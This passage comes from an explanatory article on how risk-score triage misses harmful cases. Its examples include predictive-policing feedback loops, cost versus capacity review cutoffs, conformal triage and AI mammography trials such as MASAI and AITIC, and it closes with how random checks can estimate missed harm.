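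Schubert and colleagues tested this with a second set of patients, from Chongqing in China, all of whom had undergone the invasive test. Among the untested patients at the first hospital, a model trained to recognise fully blocked arteries, which tend to show on the trace, had an AUC of 0.71, while a model trained on unstable angina, which may leave the trace normal, had an AUC of 0.31. Within 30 days, 34% of the tenth of patients that the angina model rated safest had a major event, compared with 6% of the tenth it rated most at risk. A hospital using that score for triage would have turned away the sicker group.

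Such events are an imperfect sign of missed heart disease, since some have other causes. But the blocked-artery model predicted them reasonably well, so the choice of outcome can't explain the whole reversal. In the researchers' simulations, reweighting by the trace alone did not prevent the reversal. Reweighting worked only when they included the hidden information that had influenced the doctors, which an analyst with real records would not have.

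### Comparing strict and lenient reviewers

Suppose an agency assigns cases at random to two offices. The first checks 10% of its cases and finds harm in 2% of all the cases it receives. The second checks 20% and finds harm in 3%. Because the assignment was random, both offices should have received about the same share of harmful cases, so at least 3% of the first office's cases were harmful and it found at most two-thirds of them. This calculation requires only random assignment, reasonably large numbers and reviewers who don't mistake harmless cases for harmful ones. Lakkaraju and colleagues used the same idea to study bail, relying on differences in how many defendants judges release.

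The amount of harm that both offices missed is much harder to estimate. The second office's extra checks covered 10% of all cases and found harm in 1% of all cases, so one in ten of those checks found harm. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, worked out when that rate applies to all cases. Roughly, among cases with the same record, the extra checks must fall evenly on those more and less likely to be harmful. Here that would mean 10% of all cases were harmful. But reviewers normally check the most suspicious cases first, so the extra checks would find harm at a higher rate than exists in the remaining cases, and 10% would be too high. Chen and colleagues call the assumption overly strong and also calculate a range that doesn't depend on it. In this example, anything from 3% to 83% of cases could be harmful.

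Comparing two offices can't reveal missed cases if both use the same score and the same cutoff. But an agency that reviews as many cases as its staff can handle can compare its own quiet and busy weeks, because its cutoff is lower in quiet weeks. If similar cases arrive in both, the reviews from quiet weeks show some of what the agency misses in busy weeks. This comparison can't reveal misses among cases that score below the lowest cutoff the agency has ever used.

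### Bounds and outside knowledge

Another approach is to calculate a range that must contain the true value, rather than an exact answer. *Missed Fouls under Selective Review* (Guan and Zhou, 2026) does this for NBA basketball. After close games, the league reviews the last two minutes on video. Its reports list every foul the referees called, but they list uncalled plays only if the league's reviewers consider them important enough. In 223 games from the 2015–16 season, the reports listed 591 correctly called fouls and 170 missed ones. By the league's judgment of what counts as a foul, the referees therefore called at most 591 of 761 true fouls, or about 78%. Any missed foul that the reports left out would lower that share.

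The referees called at most 78% of fouls, which is the figure if the league listed every missed foul. If it listed 60% of them, the referees called 68% of fouls, and if it listed 30%, they called 51%. The reports don't show what share of missed fouls the league listed. If every uncalled contact between players had been a foul, the referees would have called about 2%. Guan and Zhou conclude that there is no useful lower limit.

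The agency's complaints likewise put a ceiling on its recall, at 700 of 720, or 97%. Recall will be lower if some victims never complain. If 1 in 15 misses leads to a complaint, the 20 complaints imply 300 misses and a recall of 70%. The basketball ceiling is more useful than the agency's because the league's reviewers looked for missed fouls, whereas the agency waits for victims to complain.

Facts from outside the agency's records can narrow the range much further. If the agency knew from an independent survey that 0.1% of its cases, or 1,000, were harmful, it could subtract the 700 it had found and know that it had missed 300. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) uses the national rate of breast cancer in a similar way. Its data covered 54,746 women aged 45 or under in Britain. About half had a mammogram over ten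 years, and about 3% of those were diagnosed with cancer. National figures suggested that the rate for all the women was about 2%, which implies roughly 1% among those without a mammogram.

An overall rate gives the number of missed cases but doesn't identify them. To estimate each woman's risk, Balachandar and colleagues also assumed that certain features affect who gets a test only through their effect on risk. National statistics make the overall rate plausible for a common cancer, but few agencies have comparable figures for fraud or abuse. A survey from before the harm changed could also be badly out of date.

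### When the records retrain the score

Faulty records do more damage if the agency also uses them to retrain its score. The simplest way to retrain is to count every unreviewed case as harmless. The agency's 300 misses then enter the training data as harmless cases, and similar cases may rank even lower next year.

Hospital data can have the same fault. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, cite several medical studies that treated patients with no test result as healthy. The harm is uneven if doctors test some groups less than others. Women, for example, get too few tests for heart disease, so a model trained on such data may recommend testing them less often than men. Chang and Wiens propose estimating the missing results instead, but their method gives no information about patients who had no chance of being tested.

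The best-known research on such feedback concerns place-based predictive policing. PredPol, an American company founded in 2012, divided a city into squares 500 feet on a side and flagged those with the highest predicted crime for officers to patrol on each shift. Its formula, adapted from models of earthquake aftershocks, gives each square a long-run crime rate and adds a temporary increase after every recorded crime. If officers record more crime wherever they patrol, patrolling a square raises its predicted crime for later shifts.

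Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, reduced this to a model with one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls. Each red ball stands for a crime on record in area A, and each black ball for one in area B. Every day goes as follows:

1. The police draw a ball at random, note its colour and put it back.
2. The officer patrols the area of that colour.
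3. The officer finds a crime there with a probability equal to the area's true crime rate.
4. If the officer finds one, the police add a ball of that colour to the urn.

Nobody in this model is prejudiced, and the officer records crime accurately in whichever area the patrol visits. Yet if the two areas have the same crime rate, the split of patrols settles at a random value rather than at half each. That value depends on the balls in the urn at the start and on luck in the early draws. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, including 90% to 10%.

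The result is more extreme if the rates differ even slightly. Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues proved that the share of patrols going to B eventually approaches 100%. Each area gains balls in proportion to its crime rate multiplied by its number of visits, so B's small lead brings it more visits, which add more balls and lead to still more visits.

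Starting from equal numbers of balls, A's count would have to grow, on average, by a factor of about 3.5 billion before B received 90% of the patrols. No police force would keep records for long enough, so the proof is more useful for showing the direction of the errors than their eventual size. The loop is faster when the crime rates are further apart and old records drop out. The researchers also simulated two Oakland neighbourhoods over 1,000 days, with each ball having a 1% chance of disappearing every day. The patrols converged on the neighbourhood with more drug use, although it had only 57% of the two neighbourhoods' combined total.

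They also found a simple correction. After the officer finds a crime, the police draw a second ball and add a new ball for that crime only if the second ball's colour differs from the first. If 90% of patrols go to A, the police leave out about 90% of the crimes found there and only 10% of those found in B. This exactly cancels the effect of the extra visits, and the urn settles at the true ratio of 10 to 11.

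The correction is a form of reweighting and has the same weakness. It works in the urn model because the officer's destination is random, so both areas always have some chance of a visit. An agency that reviews only the 5,000 highest-scoring cases has no findings from the low-score bin to weight, so it would first need to check some of those cases at random.

Reports from the public also weaken the loop, since victims can call the police from areas where no officer is on patrol. Ensign and colleagues found that such reports reduce the error without removing it, and judging by their formula, the reduction can be large. If reports and patrol findings were weighted equally, A's share of patrols in the example would be about 46%, and the correct share is 48%. Patrols in the two Oakland neighbourhoods would split roughly 60 to 40, and the correct split is 57 to 43.

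Those figures rest on the assumption that victims report crime equally well everywhere, which is false. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) cites research showing that Americans reported only about 40% of non-fatal violent incidents and 32% of property crimes to the police between 1973 and 2005, and that men and non-white victims were less likely to report. It also cites a study that found minority neighbourhoods in Milwaukee made about 22,000 fewer emergency calls after police officers beat Frank Jude. A triage system that relies on complaints can therefore miss harm where people trust it least.

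### Drug crime in Oakland

In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) examined what PredPol's formula would do with real police records. They needed an independent estimate of where crime happened, and chose drug crime because a national health survey asks people about their drug use. They combined the survey with a simulated population matching Oakland's and estimated that drug use was fairly even across the city. But in the police data, two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

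Lum and Isaac then ran the formula on the police records for every day of 2011. It mostly flagged the areas that already had the most arrests. Black residents would have been subject to targeted policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar. This first result comes entirely from the uneven records at the start. It doesn't involve a feedback loop, because the patrols in the simulation had no effect on the records.

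For the second result, the researchers assumed that officers would record 20% more crime wherever the software sent them, and added those crimes to the next day's data. The gap between predicted crime in targeted and other areas then grew larger than it had been without the extra crimes. This simulation demonstrates the loop, but it doesn't show how strong the effect would be in practice, because the researchers chose the 20% figure themselves.

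PredPol objected that it excluded drug crime from its forecasts because drug offences "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers", as its chief executive told Mic in *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*. It also left out arrest data, according to *Minority Retort*, Motherboard's article on the Oakland police's decision to turn the software down.

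Lum and Isaac replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by HRDAG, the human rights research group where Lum worked. They said their data included crime reports that had not led to an arrest, and that such reports are uneven too. They added that the second simulation doesn't depend on their estimates of where people use drugs. Isaac later cited emails in which PredPol's lobbyist listed drug crime among the offences PredPol could predict.

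Drug possession has no victim to call the police, so officers find most of it by looking, which makes it close to the worst case for feedback loops. Burglary victims, however, have a reason to report, often for the insurance, so a system trained on burglary reports should be much less prone to a runaway loop. The Oakland study is still a good guide to triage of tax returns or benefit claims, where the agency usually learns of harm because someone reviewed the file.

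### Patrols in Los Angeles and another city

The main field evidence against added bias comes from a randomised trial in three Los Angeles police divisions between 2011 and 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 target squares chosen by either an algorithm or a human analyst, and they did not know which. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, found no significant difference in the shares of arrested people who were Black, Latino or white between algorithm days and analyst days. The algorithm's squares had about twice as many arrests as the analysts', but they also had more crime, and arrests per crime were similar or lower.

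Two of the three researchers had co-founded PredPol, but randomisation makes the comparison fairly convincing. It is a narrow comparison, because the algorithm was tested against an analyst who may have had the same biases. Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that their results can't show whether the arrests were fair to begin with. The software predicted burglary and car crime from reported crimes, and they say pessimism may be justified if a system used arrests or offences that depend on officers' discretion.

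The trial also could not have detected a loop that built up over months. The police chose between the algorithm and the analyst each day, so both kinds of day added to the same crime history, and any distortion in that history would have affected both. Longer independent tests are scarce, partly because the raw data behind predictive policing programs has not been public, as The Markup (2021) reported. There are also fewer opportunities for such tests because Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020 and Oakland banned predictive policing in January 2021, according to *Five Ethical Challenges Facing Data-Driven Policing*.

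A later study, *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023), found less reassuring results in an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people. In November 2019, the jurisdiction changed the crimes PredPol used for its predictions. The software kept producing the old list of squares after officers stopped receiving it, so Jabri could compare squares that officers were told to patrol with similar squares that they weren't. The patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 crimes per 1,000 flagged squares. They also widened the gap between Black and white people in arrests for serious violence, mainly because arrests of white people fell, and in traffic arrests, apparently because arrests of Black people rose.

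Jabri also found that the direction of the feedback depends on the type of crime. Some evidence suggested that recorded traffic incidents rose where officers patrolled, which would make those squares look worse and attract more patrols. Serious crime fell, so a formula trained on it would rate the same squares as safer and send officers elsewhere. This error is corrected if crime returns and victims report it, but until then the records understate how dangerous the square would be without a patrol.

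## Where to set the cutoff for human review

An agency has to set a cutoff for review even when it can't see which cases it misses. The simplest method is a *capacity cutoff*, which is based on staffing. If the agency has enough reviewers for 5,000 cases, it reviews the 5,000 with the highest scores, regardless of how likely harm is at the cutoff. With a *cost cutoff*, the agency works out how likely harm must be to justify the cost of a review, then reviews every case above that level, which may take more staff than it has.

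### The cost rule

A review is worth doing if the harm it can be expected to prevent costs more than the review itself:

*p* × *H* × *e* > *c*

The agency should review a case when *p* is above *c* / (*H* × *e*), where *p* is the probability that the case is harmful, *H* is the cost of the harm, *e* is the chance that a review would prevent it, and *c* is the cost of a review. Above this cutoff, the expected savings from a review, *p* × *H* × *e*, are greater than its cost.

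Suppose a review costs $10, the harm costs $50,000 and a review has a 50% chance of preventing it. Reviewing a harmful case then saves $25,000 on average, so the cutoff is a probability of harm of 10 / 25,000 = 0.0004, or 1 case in 2,500. In the million-case example, 300 of the 995,000 cases in the low-score bin are harmful, an average of about 0.0003, just below the cutoff. Reviewing the whole bin would cost $9.95 million and prevent about $7.5 million in harm (150 cases), so it would lose money.

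Part of the bin could still be worth reviewing, because its average includes both cases just under the capacity cutoff and cases with almost no chance of being harmful. If half of the 300 misses were in the top tenth of the bin, the rate there would be about 0.0015, nearly four times the cost cutoff. Reviewing that tenth would cost about $1 million and prevent $3.75 million of harm.

Now suppose the harm costs $500,000. The cutoff falls to 0.00004, or 1 case in 25,000, and the average case in the low-score bin is more than seven times as risky as that. Reviewing the whole bin would still cost $9.95 million, but it would prevent about $75 million of harm. Nothing about the score or the cases has changed, and a bin that was sensible to ignore is now well worth reading in full. (If the score could reliably pick out cases with less than a 1 in 25,000 chance of harm, the agency should still skip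 those.)

### What a capacity cutoff conceals

The agency's 5,000 reviews cost $50,000, so it can't simply spend $9.95 million, however good the return. While its staff is fixed, a capacity cutoff is a reasonable way to run the queue. An extra review then takes time from other work, and what the reviewer would have found in that time may be worth far more than $10. The cost rule is more useful to whoever sets the budget, because it shows what another reviewer would be worth.

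When an agency sets the cutoff by how many cases its staff can review, the dollar value it implicitly places on the harm stays hidden. Suppose a review costs $10 and prevents the harm in half of harmful cases, and the last case reviewed has a 2% chance of being harmful. If the harm would cost $50,000, that review is worth $500, and reviewing the next case, which the agency skips, is worth about the same. Stopping there makes sense only if the harm costs about $1,000, since 10 / (0.02 × 0.5) = 1,000. Probably nobody at the agency would defend that figure, but nobody has to, because the cutoff looks like a staffing limit.

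Calling the unreviewed cases "low risk" can also mislead, because it sounds like a finding about the case when it may only mean that reviewers had no time for it. Police resources partly determined VioGén's cutoffs, for example. Police forces using DASH also meant very different things by "high".

The usual objection to the cost rule is that nobody can defend a particular value for the harm. Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, raise this objection for breast screening, where such values are hard to define and to justify ethically. They used Mirai, an AI model, to score 114,229 past mammograms, 864 of them from women diagnosed with cancer within a year. They then simulated what would happen if radiologists never saw the scans that scored below a cutoff.

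| Mirai cutoff | Scans nobody would read | Cancers among them | Of those, cancers radiologists had caught |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 41,127 (36%) | 49 | 30 |
| 0.20 | 85,220 (75%) | 223 | 141 |

The higher cutoff maximises Youden's J, a standard statistic equal to recall plus specificity minus 1. Bernstein and colleagues call this choice mathematically optimal, but it implies a judgement about how many needless readings are acceptable to avoid missing one cancer. Youden's J gives a percentage point of recall the same weight as a percentage point of specificity, and there were 131 times as many scans without cancer as with it, so one missed cancer counts the same as 131 needless readings. If a reading cost $10, the implied cost of a missed cancer would be about $1,300.

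The lower cutoff, 0.05, comes from a more attractive rule that triage should not increase the total number of missed cancers. To make up for the 30 cancers lost at this cutoff, radiologists have to catch more of the cancers in the scans they still read, which they might do if they are less tired. Bernstein and colleagues assumed, explicitly as a hypothetical, that radiologists would catch 30% of the cancers they had previously missed in those scans, which would more than cover the loss. If the true figure is 10%, the lower cutoff misses about 17 more cancers than having radiologists read every scan.

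The 44,093 scans between the two cutoffs include 111 cancers that radiologists had caught, or about one for every 400 scans. A hospital can decide whether finding a cancer is worth 400 readings without agreeing on a dollar value for a life. This decision still applies the cost rule, and being unsure of the answer is a poor reason to let a formula set the figure at 131 instead.

### Likelihood and severity

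The cost rule requires separate estimates of probability and severity. Suppose one case has a 10% chance of causing a $1,000 loss and another has a 0.1% chance of causing a $1 million loss. A score that measures only likelihood ranks the first case far higher, but the expected loss is $100 for the first case and $1,000 for the second. If both harms are equally preventable, the second case is the better one to review.

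Many scoring systems combine the likelihood of harm and its severity into a single "risk" number or grade. Nobody can then recover the two from the score, since a 60 out of 100 could mean a likely nuisance or an unlikely disaster. Nobody can check the score against outcomes either. An agency can test a claimed probability of 10% by counting how many such cases prove harmful, but a score of 60 doesn't correspond to any particular rate of harm.

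The chance that a review will help also needs an estimate separate from the risk score. If the money has already left the country, a review may prevent nothing, even when the score is high.

Multiplying likelihood by severity is unreliable for very rare, catastrophic harms. Few models are accurate enough to distinguish a 1 in 100,000 chance from a 1 in a million chance, so the expected loss could be wrong by a factor of ten. For these harms, a fixed rule that sends every case of a certain kind to a person, whatever its likelihood score, may be safer.

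### Scores that are not probabilities

A score is *calibrated* if it matches the observed frequency of harm, so that about 4 in every 10,000 cases scored 0.0004 are harmful. A cost cutoff needs calibrated scores, but a capacity cutoff doesn't, because it uses only the order of the cases. If the true probabilities are ten times the scores, an agency that stops reviewing at a score of 0.0004 is stopping at a true probability of 0.004. It leaves unreviewed cases for which a $10 review would prevent up to $100 of expected harm.

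The AUC can't detect this error because it measures only ranking, which stays the same when every score is divided by ten. Checking calibration directly is hard for low scores, because an agency would need verdicts on tens of thousands of unreviewed cases to distinguish a rate of 4 in 10,000 from 8 in 10,000.

Scores that only rank cases can also drift from their intended distribution. Transpara, a commercial AI system for mammograms, grades scans from 1 to 10 and was designed to put about a tenth of them in each grade. In a Swedish trial, only 7.2% of scans got a 10. In a Spanish trial of the same version, 36.4% scored 8 or above, compared with the 30% implied by the design. Anyone who had planned staffing around the intended shares would have expected too many high-scoring scans in Sweden and too few in Spain.

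Even at one hospital, a cutoff can go out of date. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) tested another system, Mia, in Aberdeen. The vendor recommended recalibrating it first, but time and governance constraints ruled that out, so the researchers kept cutoffs derived from the site's older data. Mia flagged 14.6% of scans, up from 13.0% in the earlier study. The researchers suggest the increase came from either natural variation or a software update to the mammography machines.

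Updating the model can shift the scores too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared two versions of Transpara on Norwegian scans. Of the cancers that screening had found, 87.1% scored 10 with the older version and 93.5% with the newer one. Recall improved, so a figure measured on one version doesn't apply to the next.

### Several stages in a row

Organisations with a very large intake often filter it in stages, with a cheap check first and expensive ones later, as in one scan of 481 million AI transcripts. Each stage can appear to work well even when the process as a whole misses many harmful cases.

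Suppose 1,000 harmful cases enter a three-stage process. The first stage passes on 90% of them, leaving 900. The second passes on 90% of those, leaving 810, and the third passes on 80% of those, leaving 648. Overall recall is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 65%, although no stage has a recall below 80%. Making the last stage perfect would raise overall recall only to 81%, because the first two stages would already have dropped the other 19%.

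These are *conditional* recalls, meaning each is measured only on the harmful cases that reached that stage. A reviewer's recall on all cases is the wrong number to multiply. In the mammogram data, Mirai passed on 641 of the 864 cancers, or 74%, at the 0.20 cutoff. Radiologists had caught 90% of those, so the combined recall is 74% × 90%, or 67%. Using their 83% recall on all the cancers would give 61%. Their recall was higher on the cancers Mirai passed on because they and the AI tended to miss the same cancers. They had caught only 63% of those Mirai ruled out.

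### When the base rate changes

A calibrated score can become wrong without any change to the model. Suppose harm becomes twice as common, so that 2,000 of the million cases are harmful, and the new harmful cases look just like the old ones. A case scored at 0.0003 now has a true probability of harm of about 0.0006, which is above the 0.0004 cutoff. The average for the whole low-score bin is also above the cutoff, so reviewing the bin, which used to be a waste of money, would now be worth the cost.

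An agency with a capacity cutoff would probably think its reviews were going well. It would still review 5,000 cases, but precision would rise from 14% towards 28%, so reviewers would find nearly twice as many harmful cases. The number of harmful cases missed would also rise, from 300 to at least 600, but those cases wouldn't appear in the records.

The standard correction multiplies every case's odds of harm by the same number, chosen so that the average probability matches the new base rate. It works only if the agency knows the new base rate, which it can't learn from its own reviews, and if harmful cases still look the same. A May 2026 study of lung cancer patients found that the correction can also make triage more dangerous.

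### Conformal triage

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, examined a popular way of choosing a cutoff with a statistical guarantee. *Conformal prediction* takes any model's scores and returns a set of plausible outcomes for each case. Li and colleagues used models that predicted whether a patient would die within two years. With a 10% error limit, the method goes as follows:

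1. Collect some patients whose outcomes are known. For each, calculate the misfit, which is 1 minus the probability the model gave to what actually happened.
2. Sort the misfits and choose a threshold that about 90% of them don't exceed. With 31 patients, it is the 29th smallest.
3. For a new patient, calculate the misfit that each outcome would have, and keep the outcomes at or below the threshold.
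4. If only survival is left, release the patient without review. If only death is left, flag the patient as urgent. If both or neither are left, send the case to a person.

Suppose the threshold is 0.7 and the model gives a patient a 20% chance of dying. Death would have a misfit of 0.8, which is above the threshold, and survival would have a misfit of 0.2, so only survival is left and nobody reviews the case.

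The method guarantees that the set includes the true outcome for at least 90% of patients on average, provided new patients resemble those used to set the threshold. But step 2 pools survivors with people who died, so the errors allowed for 10% of patients can all fall on those who died. In this group 22.8% died, and the guarantee covers only 56% of them. If harm affects less than 10% of cases, the guarantee covers none of the harmful cases. In the million-case example, a system could release every harmful case and still be right 99.9% of the time.

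Li and colleagues found that this happens in practice. They applied models to 123 patients, 28 of whom died within two years. The models had been trained on another group with a higher death rate. They split the patients at random 200 times, using 31 to correct the scores for the lower death rate, 31 to set the threshold and 61 to test the result. Before the correction, a model based on clinical data released nobody from review. After it, the share of patients needing review fell to 42.5%, but the system released 39% of the patients who died. Overall coverage, which the guarantee applies to, fell only from 91.7% to 91.0%, so a hospital tracking only coverage and workload would have considered the correction a success.

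The obvious remedy is to set a separate threshold for each outcome. When the system did this, it released from review only 1.7% of the patients who died, but it sent 95.6% of all patients to review, so it saved almost no work. At a 10% error limit, the method needs at least nine deaths to set a threshold for death, and with fewer it can't release anyone. A group of 31 patients contained about seven deaths on average, which is too few. This failure is at least safe, because a lack of evidence leads to more review rather than less.

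The study is small, and its repeated splits reuse the same 123 people, so the 39% is very uncertain. In one split in twenty, the system released 77% or more of those who died. The correction also isn't always the cause. With or without it, a second model, based on features of the patients' scans, released about 41% of the patients who died. But the weakness in the guarantee is arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on the sample, and it gets worse as harm gets rarer.

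### The MASAI trial

The strongest evidence that low-scored cases can safely get less human attention comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening or to screening that used the Transpara software to score scans. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports that one radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software also marked suspicious areas on scans scoring 8 or more.

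*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the result that matters most for blind spots, a count of *interval cancers*. These are cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

| | With AI | Standard |
|---|---:|---:|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
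| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Recall (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |

In a trial of AI-supported breast cancer screening, radiologists did 44% less reading and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. The subtitle of Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, "Fewer missed cancer cases", slightly overstates the results. The AI group had 11 fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, but that difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.41), and the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that the AI procedure was at most 20% worse, and the result was narrowly within that limit.

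The increase in recall is statistically significant, but it comes mostly from the 76 extra cancers found at screening, and only 11 fewer cancers appeared in the next two years. Some of the remaining 65 extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that the next screening would have caught, and a few might never have caused harm. Finding cancers early is still valuable, and most of the 76 were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes.

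Against the overall trend, radiologists found fewer invasive lobular cancers with AI (31) than without it (40). These cancers can be hard to see on a mammogram, and Hernström and colleagues considered whether they tend to get low scores, although an earlier study had not found that. The numbers are too small to settle the question, but anyone adopting the system should keep counting these cancers separately, because a good overall total can hide this kind of gap.

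MASAI supports a narrower claim about AI triage than the general one it is often cited for. At least one radiologist still read every woman's scan, so a low score could not exempt a scan from human review. The trial also tested the triage together with the marks on suspicious areas, so the marks may have produced much of the gain. Having only one radiologist read each low-scored scan may have caused them to miss some cancers, which the total doesn't show.

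### Scans that nobody reads

A Spanish trial, AITIC, tested what would happen if no radiologist saw the low-scored scans. OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that the trial included 31,301 women in Córdoba. The AI strategy automatically classed scans scoring 1 to 7 as normal, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Every scan also had two separate readings without AI, so the women were no worse off if the software was wrong.

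The AI strategy cut reading by 63.6% and found 228 cancers, compared with 198 for standard reading. The share of women called back for further tests was also higher, at 5.5% instead of 4.8%. Allegretto reported in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* that this increase met the trial's target, but a relative rise of 14.8% is well outside the 5% margin that OncoDaily gives.

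Radiologists in the trial read the low-scored scans anyway, which showed how many cancers they would have missed by skipping those scans. Of the 19,917 scans that would have gone unread, 11 had cancers that standard reading caught, or about 1 in 1,800. This elusion rate is very low, but it excludes any cancers the radiologists also missed. Nine of the 11 were in tomosynthesis scans, a form of mammography that builds a three-dimensional image, although less than half of the scans were of this type.

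Leaving the 19,917 low-scored scans unread missed 11 cancers. The 54 cancers that only the AI strategy found don't offset those misses, because radiologists found them by reading other scans with AI support, and a clinic could keep that support while also having someone read the low-scored scans. Where radiologists are scarce, a clinic could still reasonably accept the misses, particularly if the radiologists use the time saved to find more cancers elsewhere.

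*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian simulation on 30,724 past examinations, in which AI triage could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. In the Mirai simulation, also run on past scans, a cutoff of 0.20 left 75% of scans unread, and these included 141 of the 716 cancers that radiologists had caught, or about 20%. This difference is a good reason to test each system locally before anyone stops reading scans.

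### Why screening can count its misses

A tumour that the software and the radiologists all miss is usually found eventually. It may keep growing until the woman notices a lump and sees a doctor, after which a laboratory confirms the diagnosis and a registry records it. These steps don't depend on the score her mammogram got, so researchers can match the registry to the scans and count the misses directly. This is how the MASAI team knew that the AI group had at least 420 cancers, 338 found at screening and 82 later.

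The count is imperfect because some interval cancers began after the scan and some slow ones take more than two years to appear. Both problems should affect the two randomly assigned groups about equally, so the comparison is still valid. The count also takes years. The last women joined MASAI in December 2022, and the interval-cancer results came out in 2026. In Aberdeen, where screening is every three years, de Vries and colleagues are still waiting for theirs and say they can't yet measure the true sensitivity of either the AI or the human readers.

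The same follow-up also reveals cancers that people missed. In the Norwegian comparison of Transpara versions, about 45% of interval cancers had received the top score of 10, although radiologists had cleared those women. In Aberdeen, people re-examined 1,345 scans that Mia had flagged but two readers had cleared, and found 11 more cancers.

A tax agency could copy MASAI's design by applying a strict cutoff to one group of returns and a lenient one to the other, but it has no registry where undeclared income is later recorded.

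## Random checks of low-scored cases

An agency with no equivalent of a cancer registry can still get the missing verdicts, by having people review some of the cases its score passed over. The argument for choosing those cases at random has three premises:

1. The agency's records can't show how many harmful cases it missed.
2. Reviewing cases drawn with known probabilities can show it, within limits that the agency can calculate.
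3. The answer is worth more than the reviews cost.

An agency's records could look the same whether its risk score missed 30 harmful cases or 3,000. Randomly checking low-scored cases can reveal the difference because the selection doesn't depend on whether a case is harmful. If the agency checks 1% of low-scored cases, it will on average draw 1% of the misses, so multiplying the number it finds by 100 gives an estimate of the total. This works regardless of why the score failed, but it requires a complete list of low-scored cases, truly random selection rather than staff picking files that feel random, and reviewers who can recognise harm.

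Even 1,000 random checks would usually be enough for the agency to tell whether it had missed 3,000 harmful cases or 30. It would have a 95% chance of finding at least one if it had missed 3,000, and a 3% chance if it had missed 30.

The third premise depends on what the agency could do with the answer. With the earlier figures ($10 a review, $50,000 per harm and a 50% chance of preventing it), reviewing the whole bin would cost $9.95 million. It would prevent $75 million of harm if there were 3,000 misses but only $750,000 if there were 30, so $10,000 of random checks could settle whether the full review is worth its cost. The checks would be worth much less if the agency had no money for more reviews and no intention of changing its score. They would also be worth less if the agency already knew there were 300 to 500 misses, because 1,000 checks can't reliably detect a difference that small.

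### Few finds, lost reviews and intrusion

Random checks mainly serve to measure how many harmful cases the risk scores miss. Most of them find nothing. In the running example, reviewers would find one harmful case in about 3,300 checks, compared with one in seven in the ordinary queue. A manager who judged the checks by how many harmful cases they found would soon cancel them, even though 1,000 harmless files are strong evidence against the scenario with 3,000 misses.

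A more serious objection is that random checks take reviews away from the ordinary queue. If the agency moves 1,000 of its 5,000 reviews to random checks, it stops reviewing the 1,000 lowest-scoring cases in the queue. If 3% of those are harmful, about 30 harmful cases that people would have caught will go through, and the random checks will probably catch none. That loss may be acceptable once, to learn whether the score works at all, but too large to repeat every month. The agency could spread the checks out at 20 a week, or about 1,000 a year, but pooling a year's checks gives an average that hides any change during the year.

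Random checks also fall on people whom nobody has any evidence against. *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions* found that police officers frisked even the lowest-risk people more than 40% of the time. If officers had frisked only those likely to be armed, they could have spared many people, particularly minorities, and recovered almost as many weapons. This is a good argument against searching indiscriminately for weapons. But a sample meant for measurement can be far smaller, and 1,000 checks would reach only about one in a thousand low-scored cases.

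The intrusiveness of each check probably matters more than the number of checks. Rereading a tax return barely affects the taxpayer, while a house visit or a body search imposes seriously on the person. An agency can start with records it already holds and contact the person only if something looks wrong, but it will then miss harm that leaves no sign in those records. Where only a very intrusive check would work, the objection to random checks may well be strong enough to rule them out, and the agency then has to accept that it doesn't know its miss rate.

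### What a sample with no finds can prove

If the elusion rate is *E* and the agency checks *n* cases at random, the chance that it finds no harm is (1 − *E*)ⁿ. In the running example, the agency has about a 74% chance of finding no harm in 1,000 checks, even though the score misses 30% of the harm.

If the agency finds nothing in *n* random checks, it can be 95% confident that the elusion rate is at most 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The bound is the elusion rate *E* at which the agency would find nothing only 5% of the time. Setting (1 − *E*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives an *E* of almost exactly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

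With 1,000 checks, that limit is 0.3%. Since 0.3% of 995,000 is about 3,000 misses, recall could be as low as 700 of 3,700, or 19%.

| Random checks | Chance of no finds with 300 misses | Most misses possible after no finds | Lowest recall possible after no finds |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 74% | 2,985 | 19% |
| 3,000 | 40% | 995 | 41% |
| 10,000 | 5% | 299 | 70% |

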